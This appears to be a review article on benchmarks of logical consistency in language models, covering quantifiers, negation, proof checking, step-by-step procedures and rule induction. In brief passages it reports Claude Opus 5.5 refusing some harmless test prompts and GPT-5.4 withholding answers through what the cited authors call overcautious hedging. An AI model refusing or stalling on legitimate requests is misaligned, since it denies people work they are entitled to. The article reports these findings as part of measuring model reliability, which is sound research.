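Accuracy dropped on the 250 quantifier questions because GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" more often, 5 times with reasoning off and 119 times with high effort. All of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. Its other 131 answers at high effort, each a yes or a no, were all correct. Gu and Chen describe this as overcautious hedging.

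The model and the answer key may also have followed different conventions. In traditional logic, a statement about all As presupposes that there are some, which logicians call "existential import". "All unicorns are hairy animals" therefore implies that some unicorns are hairy animals. In modern logic this doesn't follow, because the first statement is also true if there are no unicorns. A question that moves from "all" to "some" therefore has the answer "yes" under the traditional convention and "cannot be determined" under the modern one.

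Test designers don't agree on the convention either. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a syllogism competition, reports that the organisers assumed existential import while standard proof software does not. The team had to add the missing "some A is B" statements before its prover could reach the expected answers.

Good evidence suggests that reasoning models lean towards the modern convention. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,600 syllogisms in 24 forms, all valid in traditional logic. Nine forms are invalid in modern logic because they need existential import. GPT-5 followed the modern rules on every item, and o3 did so on at least 99.5% in each condition. Training a model to reason also pushed it in this direction. On English syllogisms about things that exist, the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic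 on 69.6% of items with its thinking mode off and 97.7% with it on. Asking models to think step by step had a weaker effect. CRTBench shows a similar pattern. High effort greatly changed GPT-5.4's quantifier answers, but a step-by-step prompt left its overall family score unchanged.

Two other results suggest that the convention isn't the whole explanation. The first is that o4-mini missed only about five base questions in the entire benchmark. OpenAI released o4-mini alongside o3, so one would expect it to follow the modern convention too. GPT-5.4 at high effort withheld an answer on 24 of the 50 quantifier base questions, and if the answers to those questions depended on existential import, o4-mini should have missed a similar number.

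GPT-5.4's 119 withheld answers were also spread unevenly over the versions. A model that always followed one convention would withhold its answer in every version of the affected families. The nearly equal counts for base questions (24), negation flips (26) and quantifier rewrites (26) fit that pattern. However, GPT-5.4 also withheld its answer on 38 double negations and only 5 contrapositives. Either the model was inconsistent on these versions, or some of the rewordings were not fully equivalent. The three families that Gu and Chen print in full come from other categories, so the paper doesn't show how many quantifier questions depend on the convention. The fall to 20% is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning damages a model's logic. Adding "there is at least one A" to the premises would remove the ambiguity.

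### Questions that invite a yes

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, then Savir will probably be there. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid inference patterns and three invalid ones. Each pattern appears in an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), so a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time.

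Hasan and colleagues expose such models by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, then reporting the lower figure as the "competence floor". A model that always says yes scores zero, and random guessing between yes and no scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. Hasan and colleagues turned off reasoning text wherever they could, so these scores describe immediate answers.

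Accuracy also differed between two ways of writing the same negation. When the question contained "incorrect" or "invalid", Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time. When it contained "not correct" or "not valid", accuracy fell to 17.5%, and the share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%, and the average across all 29 models fell from 52.3% to 33.6%.

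Someone who asks "Is it not correct that she will come?" usually expects the listener to agree, and "yes" then means "yes, it is correct". Hasan and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity accounts for the difference, and the size of the drop supports their explanation. A confused model would score around 50%, but Sonnet scored 17.5%. Reading Sonnet's "yes" as "yes, it is correct" and its "no" as the opposite would raise its score to 82.5%, close to its score with the unambiguous wording. The same reading would give Opus 79.2%. These models seem to have drawn much the same inferences under both wordings and expressed them differently. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, by Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, treats agreement-seeking phrases as a separate variation, which keeps their effect apart from that of negation.

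Some answers in the key are also debatable. If Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The key's answer is yes, because "might" does not imply "probably". But the premise leaves the probability open, so "no" is also a reasonable reply. On negated questions about invalid inferences, Opus scored 24.8% and Gemma 4 31B scored 37.2%, which lowered their floors. When the question asked explicitly whether a conclusion was valid or invalid to draw, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% after rounding. The weakest models' low floors are harder to attribute to the answer key. Qwen3 0.6B accepted almost everything, including 97% of the invalid inferences when the question was affirmative.

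A similar problem affects one of the benchmark's wording comparisons. If two things are each probable, it does not follow that both together are probable. Sonnet rejected this inference in 96.5% of cases about two people at one party, but in only 56.5% of cases about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, and they do have the same form, but someone who gives a presentation at an event will normally be attending it, which makes the second conclusion much more reasonable. Sonnet may have rejected the inference less often for that reason.

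### Making the answers to a claim and its denial agree

In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a method that keeps a model's answers to a statement and its denial consistent while the model is answering. It applies to questions that can be answered true, false or unknown. If the answer for a hypothesis is true, the answer for its denial must be false, and vice versa. If one answer is unknown, the other must be too.

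The method first asks the model about the hypothesis and its denial in separate prompts. If one answer is true and the other false, it accepts them. If either is unknown, it asks the model again, telling it to name the missing premise if the answer is still unknown. If only one answer is then definite, the method derives the other from it. If both are still unknown, it asks two narrower yes-or-no questions about whether the premises entail the hypothesis and whether they entail its denial. It changes the result only if exactly one answer is yes. If the model has called both the hypothesis and its denial true, or both false, a final prompt makes it choose between them.

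Huang and colleagues tried this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of short stories with hypotheses to judge, using versions already translated into logical formulas. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%. Both are older models, and they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The method used an average of between four and five calls per problem. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question that many times, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

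Most of the improvement came from fewer needless "unknown" answers. When asked once, Sonnet answered "unknown" on 72.6% of the problems that had a definite answer, and the method reduced this to 53.3%. The method also made Sonnet overconfident on some problems whose correct answer was "unknown", raising the number on which it gave a definite answer from 13 to 21.

Huang and colleagues warn that "consistency is not the same as truth". Their method guarantees that every final answer is consistent with an answer to the statement's negation, yet about half of Sonnet's final answers were wrong. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would also be perfectly consistent.

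### Inconsistency that comes from the test

Gu and Chen set the temperature to zero to limit random variation between runs. o4-mini has no temperature setting, so it achieved the best family score despite some randomness. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In both of the GPT-5.2 examples that Huang and colleagues print, the model gave a definite answer when asked once but answered "unknown" when their method put the same hypothesis to it, with the temperature at zero each time. A tester can measure this variation by asking the base question as many times as the family has rewordings, then attribute only the inconsistency above that level to the wording.

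The program that reads the answers can also create differences. Gu and Chen left out five of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs that their program could not interpret, too few to matter. Hasan and colleagues read only the first word of each answer and counted anything except yes or no as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave such answers 61.5% of the time, so its accuracy of 20.2% reflects its format more than its logic. When they let Qwen3 4B answer freely, up to 96% of its outputs were unusable, so they restricted it to yes and no.

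Scoring methods can matter even more. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators either read the answer a model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit, found that the choice of method could reverse a ranking on a cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written answers.

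Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. It fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether the written answers were right. The ranking of the models also became much more stable.

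Hua and colleagues' evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates and found that the model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. Hua and colleagues also didn't reword the questions, so they didn't test whether a model can handle a contrapositive or a double negation.

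Faulty rewordings are another source of false alarms. *FormInv*, a protocol for testing mathematical reasoning, includes an audit of its own automatically generated paraphrases. Of those that varied connectives such as "if" and "unless", 47% had changed the meaning. An audit of MathCheck, a published benchmark, found four faulty paraphrases in 129 groups, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. If most models "fail" the same rewording, it is worth checking for errors.

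A model can also score low on whole sets of questions simply because errors on individual questions add up. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that GPT-4.1, the best of 18 models, answered 83.0% of questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of question sets. The sets contain just under four questions on average. If a set passes only when every answer is right, independent errors at that accuracy would bring the score down to about 49%. The 36-point gap between the two scores is therefore little evidence that models have extra difficulty with related questions.

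*FormInv* avoids this problem by using only theorems that every model judged correctly in their original wording. Rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of these 43 theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%. The two models had the same accuracy on the original wordings, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. This is much better evidence of sensitivity to wording than a raw gap between single-question and whole-set scores.

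The order of the premises should make no difference to a deduction, because "A and B" and "B and A" are equivalent. But a model reads the premises in sequence, and may do better when each one appears just before it is needed. *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2025) includes this kind of swap among its logical rewrites, and *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reorders clauses, renames variables and adds filler. If a model changes its answer after such a swap, the mistake is in how it reads the prompt. A tester who rewrites a rule and moves it at the same time can't tell which change had the effect, so the order should stay fixed unless the test is about order.

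### The strongest models in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent results, from November 2026. Its benchmark tests whether a model can do a simple task every time, using 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family differ in names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, but are equally hard. The correct answer may also differ, so a model that fails one variant has not necessarily contradicted itself.

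Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt, then estimated the chance that four answers drawn at random for each of the four prompts in a family would all be right. A model that misses one of its six answers to one prompt and gets everything else right scores only a third for that family.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and a family score of 92.4%. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 70% of the time. Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model missed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking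 again or taking a majority vote can help only with the prompts that a model sometimes gets right.

A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures had been independent. But different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three, even though people had checked that it was clear and had the same logic as the others.

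Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, rather than to logic. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on those with images. Extra reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

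Only two of the 136 families test logical deduction and four test finding a pattern. Quality checks removed every family from a planned category for inductive and probabilistic reasoning. In the larger pool of candidate prompts, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. The average of 86% is lower than it would be on everyday questions because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model from spring or summer 2026 had failed. The scoring also lowers the average slightly. Claude Opus 5.5 refused some harmless prompts, and counting its refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

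## Tests that lengthen a deduction or ask for a proof

A tester can also keep the rule the same and make the deduction longer. Concluding that Rex is a mammal from "all dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a dog" takes the same rule as working through a chain of twenty such statements. If a model can handle two statements but not twenty, it has the rule but fails to carry it out over the longer chain, perhaps because it loses its place or miscopies a statement.

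Unless a model gets every step right, its accuracy will fall as deductions get longer, because each step adds another chance of error. If errors are independent, a model with 98% accuracy per step would complete a twenty-step deduction only 67% of the time. Accuracy would have to fall more steeply than this to show that the model handles later steps worse than early ones.

Early tests of this kind used invented words so that a model couldn't answer from prior knowledge. PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023), gives a model statements such as "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "Sam is a wumpus", and asks about a conclusion up to five steps away. The GPT-3 models of the time usually made valid single steps, but often picked an unhelpful one when several valid steps were available. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs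 Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) rate the test as highly saturated and note that it needs only one rule of inference (if P then Q; P; therefore Q).

### DeduCE: counting the steps in a word problem

A longer deduction can be harder because it has more statements to keep track of or because more steps remain. In *DEDUCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes by writing the start of the solution for the model. In one of their problems, Yasna has books of 60 and 12 pages and wants to finish both in 6 weeks, reading the same amount each day. The solution adds the pages to get 72, converts the weeks to 42 days, and divides to get about 1.7 pages a day. If the tester supplies the page total, the number of days is one "hop" away and the pages per day are two hops away.

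deductive consistency (k, l) = problems where the value l hops after the first k steps is right ÷ all problems

The k supplied steps act as extra premises. Fixing the number of hops matters because extra steps would otherwise seem to help simply by leaving less of the problem to solve. Despite its name, the score measures accuracy against a reference solution, so a model can lose marks by taking a different valid route. This was rare, since the models' solutions covered about 97% to 99% of the reference values.

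The problems come from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems that models may have memorised. To create new versions, Pandey and colleagues had Llama-3-70B turn each problem and its solution into a template with blanks for the numbers, and write a Python program that computes every intermediate value. They dropped any problem whose program failed to reproduce the original solution. For the rest, they drew new numbers, ran the program to compute the correct values, and filled in the template. Of 1,000 problems, 165 passed the checks for all six models under test, and the team made ten new versions of each problem.

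The models are all open models from 2024 and are no longer current. The last column shows the result expected if five steps were independent and each were as reliable as the first.

| Model | 1 hop | 5 hops | Five independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 93.7% | 83.2% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 89.1% | 76.1% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 70.8% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88.4% | 84.1% | 54% |
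| Phi-3.5-mini | 85.6% | 66.2% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 49.9% | 26% |

Pandey and colleagues summarise the fall as 15–30%, but it ranges from 4 to 26 points. Every model also declined more slowly than it would have if its first-step errors had simply compounded. One reason is that a later value doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. In Yasna's problem, the number of days comes one hop after the page total but doesn't depend on it. The results are good evidence that errors build up, but they don't show that later steps are harder.

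The number of supplied steps made little difference. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 79.8% with one and 79.1% with five. This may hold only for short problems. Pandey and colleagues also generated artificial arithmetic chains of up to 12 hops, and on these Qwen2.5-Math-72B fell from 79.7% with one supplied step to 20.3% with twelve. Scores also fell as the number of hops increased, but by very different amounts across models. Between 1 hop and 12, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 84.7% to 60.8% and Qwen2.5-72B from 68.7% to 4.2%.

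On the original GSM8K problems, all six models scored essentially 100% at every hop. Pandey and colleagues conclude that memorisation had masked the decline. Memorisation may well have contributed, but they kept only problems whose original version every model answered correctly, so the perfect scores partly result from this selection. The new numbers also make the arithmetic harder. In one version, James writes a 36-page letter to 71 friends 32 times a week.

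Arithmetic accounts for much of the decline. Pandey and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors, and it found more calculation errors than logical ones for every model at every level of difficulty. Llama-3-8B, for example, set up a problem about model trains correctly and then multiplied 1,136 by 2 to get 2,268. But GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It marked down a model for finding 18,432 vampires in a village of 33 people, although the arithmetic was right and the random numbers in the problem had made the story impossible.

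### Proofs that a program can check

Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed the arithmetic and the stories. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or restore missing parts. Most of the tasks use only letters combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if". In one problem, the premises are B, "either not B, or if not A then C", and "if C then both A and not B", and the goal is A. A proof can start by assuming that A is false. Since B is true, the second premise then gives C, and the third gives A, which contradicts the assumption, so A must be true.

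The model has to write this argument in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full. A program then checks the proof and accepts a step only if it correctly applies a rule to statements already established. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran two versions of this checker. The strict version rejects a proof for any mistake. The lenient version repairs missing brackets and slips such as using the rule for the left half of "A and C" to obtain C, but still rejects conclusions that don't follow.

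The table gives results for three proof-writing tasks, with the lenient score first and the strict score second. The short problems typically involve three letters, so there are only eight combinations of true and false. The circuit problems have about 18 letters, and the model must prove that at least one component of a faulty circuit is broken. The puzzles are disguised versions of problems such as colouring a map with three colours. For these, the model states each conclusion and cites up to five earlier statements, but needn't name any rules. A logic solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the cited statements.

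| Model | Short problems | Circuits | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 92% | 94% / 44% | 72% / 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% / 84% | 87% / 12% | 53% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% / 93% | 14% / 10% | 44% / 41% |
| GPT-5 | 92% / 62% | 41% / 3% | 37% / 33% |
| o3 | 80% / 53% | 39% / 6% | 22% / 19% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences between the columns are still useful. Claude Opus 4.5 had the joint best score on short problems and nearly failed the circuits, so success on short deductions was a poor guide to success on longer ones. The gap between GPT-5.2's two scores on circuits, 87% and 12%, depends almost entirely on whether a procedural slip counts as a reasoning error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in an unfamiliar notation, but they also point out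 that the notation takes only a few pages to describe and that a deduction test is partly meant to measure how well a model follows stated rules.

Every model's accuracy fell as the circuits got larger. GPT-5 and o3 dropped below 40% on the largest ones, while Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect under lenient checking. On the puzzles, size mattered much less than structure. The leading models solved nearly all the puzzles that consist of long chains of implications, even though these are among the largest.

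No model reached 40% on a family of puzzles whose contradiction depends on counting. Each puzzle has two sets of points joined by lines. Every point on the left needs at least half of its lines selected, every point on the right allows at most half, and the resulting totals conflict. Someone who saw the picture could find the contradiction by counting. After the puzzle is translated into "and", "or" and "not", no small group of statements conflicts, and the model has to reconstruct the count from dozens of them. Lengthening a deduction is therefore a reliable way to vary difficulty only when every added step is of the same kind.

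### Rejecting one's own proof steps

ProofGrid also tests consistency directly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took the faulty puzzle proofs of nine leading models, picked one invalid step from each proof, and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. They tested between 58 and 161 steps per model. Every model rejected all of its invalid steps and, on average, rated the question as easier than "easy". For instance, GPT-5.2 had concluded A15 from "A16 or A15" in the middle of a proof, but when asked about that inference alone, it answered that A15 could be false if A16 was true.

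All of these steps were invalid, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. But the models also gave correct counterexamples, which they couldn't have done by rejecting every step blindly. In some of the errors, the model may have just cited the wrong premise. For example, Gemini 3.1 inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is a textbook fallacy, but the premise listed just before, "if not A4 then not A10", would have made the step valid. Even if it did cite the wrong premise, it still wrote down an inference that it rejects when asked.

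Even a low error rate per line can spoil a long proof. In the puzzle task, GPT-5.2 made a logical error on about 0.9% of its lines and GPT-5 on 4.0%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a 50-line proof would be more than a third at GPT-5.2's rate and 87% at GPT-5's.

Checking a whole proof was harder for models than judging a single step, so a model may not catch these errors by rereading its proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave the models 300 puzzle proofs, 53 of them corrupted. GPT-5.2 scored 84% overall, barely above the 82% that a model would get by calling every proof correct. It located the error in only 64% of the corrupted proofs, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 did much better, scoring 96% overall and almost as high on the corrupted proofs.

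### Telling the model the procedure

In ProofGrid, a model has to find a proof as well as write it out. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, removed the search. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and told it how to decide: assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. (The test belongs to a larger argument, which they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, about whether finite examples can ever fix a rule.)

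Barman and colleagues give no figures for that collapse, but they do for a similar test with addition. The prompt sets out the school method as a procedure: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits, and repeat. The model has to record the state after every round and then give the sum. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0% and Qwen3-32B's from 90% to 39%. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B still did better with the procedure than when asked for the sum directly (26%) or told to work step by step in its own way (14%). The other models hardly ever did better with the procedure than with the better of those two alternatives.

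The recorded states show that even the correct sums rarely came from the procedure. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, ended with a state that implies 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, it removed the digits correctly almost every time, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Scoring only the final answers would therefore overstate how often the model followed the procedure.

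These results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, because Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and Barman and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps, but not always. In Pandey and colleagues' artificial chains, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73.9% at 1 hop to 33.3% at 12, a steeper drop than the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B showed. GPT-5 and o3, which are also reasoning models, failed on the larger circuits, while Gemini 3.1 hardly declined over the same range. Most likely, better reasoning lets models handle longer problems before they collapse. Only tests with even longer problems could show whether the strongest models still collapse at some length.

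Running code would change the task, and neither the list test nor the addition test allowed it. The same line of Python can check whether every number in a list is positive, whether the list has ten numbers or ten thousand. The model's own reasoning would then no longer grow with the list, and it could make mistakes only in writing the program or passing it the right numbers. Such a test would measure whether the model can state the procedure exactly, because the interpreter would do the repetitive work that Llama failed at.

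### Computer-checked proofs of open problems

In the autumn of 2026, AI models produced deductions far beyond anything in these benchmarks. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. As Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a proof checked by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

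Models can do this even though their recent predecessors inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Progress explains part of the difference, since ProofGrid's results come from earlier models, but the two kinds of evidence also measure different things. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt. With 500 independent attempts and a checker that discards the failures, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and that proof won't show how many attempts failed. In ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, the same model would get one attempt per problem with no checker, and would score 1%.

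A computer-checked proof is excellent evidence of what a model can prove with search and checking. It doesn't show how often the same model, asked once and without tools, would make a mistake in a fifty-step deduction. A low score on unaided deduction is also no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted.

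## Tests that ask for a rule from examples

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, the rule could be "double the number" or "raise 2 to the power of the number". Adding the example that 3 becomes 6 rules out the second rule but leaves infinitely many others.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that all emeralds not examined by then are blue.

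In Saul Kripke's version, a person has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

Barman and colleagues use this argument to criticize ordinary benchmarks. A model's training text is a finite record of use, like the person's past sums, and a test set only adds more finite cases, even if it contains unusually large numbers. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model has the rule. People are in a similar position, but Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its members. A benchmark can't provide this ongoing correction because it is a fixed list of judgements about particular cases.

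The argument applies equally to the tests that Barman and colleagues propose instead, such as the addition procedure with up to 35 digits. Any set of sums they could run would fit some quus-like rule. So no test can prove that a model has a rule, though a test can give good evidence that it lacks one.

Testers can make the task well posed by limiting which rules are allowed. If the rule has to be a straight line, the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 leave only doubling. A preference for simple rules also helps, without forbidding any rule, because it favors addition over a rule with a special case at 57. Barman and colleagues reply that building such a preference into a model doesn't give it a general ability to follow rules. They may be right, but that doesn't make the test unfair.

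However, a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". A tester who rewards short rules therefore has to choose the language for stating them first.

Chen and colleagues favour a score called observation coverage, which is how many of the examples the proposed rule reproduces when run as a program. If the model has seen only the inputs 1 and 2, doubling the input and raising two to the power of the input both get full marks. So does a "rule" that merely lists the examples. The tests below differ mainly in how they avoid rewarding such a list.

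### Hero's Journey: enough examples to fix the rule

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem by choosing the examples carefully. In their text game, Hero's Journey, a warrior must defeat a castle's guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class (such as ranger or captain) and role (such as prophet or berserker). The model isn't told the rule, but reads accounts of earlier adventures and then meets a guardian whose combination of class and role doesn't appear in those accounts.

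A guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and the guardian's role might determine its colour. If the accounts show only that a ranger-prophet called for a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon for a short purple one, a reader can't tell whether "large" goes with rangers or with prophets. Zheng and colleagues require every task to meet an identifiability condition, meaning that the accounts contain enough information to recover the rule. In this example, every class and role must appear at least once, and the accounts must connect them through pairs of guardians that differ in only one trait.

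The same condition works when class and role each add something to the weapon's size. If a ranger-prophet needs size 4, a ranger-berserker size 3 and a captain-prophet size 2, then a captain-berserker needs

2 + 3 − 4 = 1

because swapping prophet for berserker lowers the size by 1 whatever the class. Without the ranger-prophet account, the other two would leave the answer open.

This guarantee holds only among rules of the intended form. A rule that adds up the traits for every guardian so far and treats the captain-berserker as an exception also fits the accounts. Zheng and colleagues claim only that the intended rule is recoverable, which is enough for a fair test.

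The game has eight types of task. In four, the hidden rule selects an item. In the other four, it adds steps to the journey, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion before or after buying the weapon. Both groups use the same four kinds of rule: the traits add up, each trait controls a separate feature, the class decides what the role controls, or one role overrides the class. The prompts also include four distractor accounts with no pattern.

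To control for background knowledge, Zheng and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini performed almost the same, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better on the item tasks.

A player could also win by trying every weapon in turn. The action budget therefore allows only as many full attempts as there are options, and early success earns more. With n options, success on attempt t earns

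efficiency = (n/t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

which is 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the last. With five options, it is 0.375 for the second attempt and about 0.17 for the third. (The paper's own worked example gives 0.42 for the third, apparently because it leaves out the first "− 1".) The score for acting is the success rate multiplied by this efficiency. For a separate score, the model describes the rule in words and another model grades the description as wrong, partly right or right.

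Brute-force search scores zero only if it tries the right option last. Trying the options in random order without repeats always succeeds within the budget, and under the formula it scores 0.42 on average with three options and 0.23 with nine. The table compares this baseline with the scores of the two best models and of people. Each pair lists the score for acting first and the score for stating second.

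| Task | Options | Random search (acting) | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item: traits add up | 5 | 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Item: separate features | 9 | 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Item: class decides what role controls | 6 | 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Item: one role overrides | 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
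| Steps: traits add up | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| Steps: separate features | 4 | 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Steps: class decides what role controls | 3 | 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Steps: one role overrides | 4 | 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.71 |

Across the eight tasks, people scored on average 13 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, the best model overall, at acting on the rule and 30 points higher at stating it. But at least one of the two models beat people at acting on the rule in three of the four item tasks. On the step tasks, the models rarely did better than random search and often did much worse.

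The contrast between items and steps is clearest in the tasks with separate features. The logic is the same for both, and the right answer never appears in the accounts, so copying can't help. Both models did very well with items and almost completely failed with steps. Part of the difficulty was carrying out the steps, since GPT-5.4-mini's average on the step tasks was 27 points higher when it only had to name the right process than it was in the game.

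The human figures are rough. Zheng and colleagues recruited seven people, who played one version of each task, so one person could move the human average for a task by up to 14 points. People also lost marks by mistyping names or walking to the wrong place. As for the models, none of the six was among the strongest of mid-2026, and a cap of 512 tokens per reply (a few hundred words) left them little room to reason.

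Zheng and colleagues also used identifiability to check whether the models were using the rule at all. They varied the number of accounts from none to twice as many as were needed to identify the rule. On four of the eight tasks, scores rose until the accounts were sufficient and then levelled off, as expected if the models were finding the rule. On the item task in which the class decides what the role controls, scores peaked while the accounts were still insufficient and then fell. At the peak, only a few weapons had appeared, so a model that copied one of them had a good chance of being right. Correlations between stating the rule and acting on it also suggest that the models sometimes found the rule, mostly on the item tasks.

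### InAbHyD: marks for the simplest explanation

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) scores simplicity directly. Its benchmark, InAbHyD, uses invented creatures like those in PrOntoQA, but it leaves out some of the general statements and lists observations that the missing statements would explain. In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The intended hypothesis is "dalpists are rainy".

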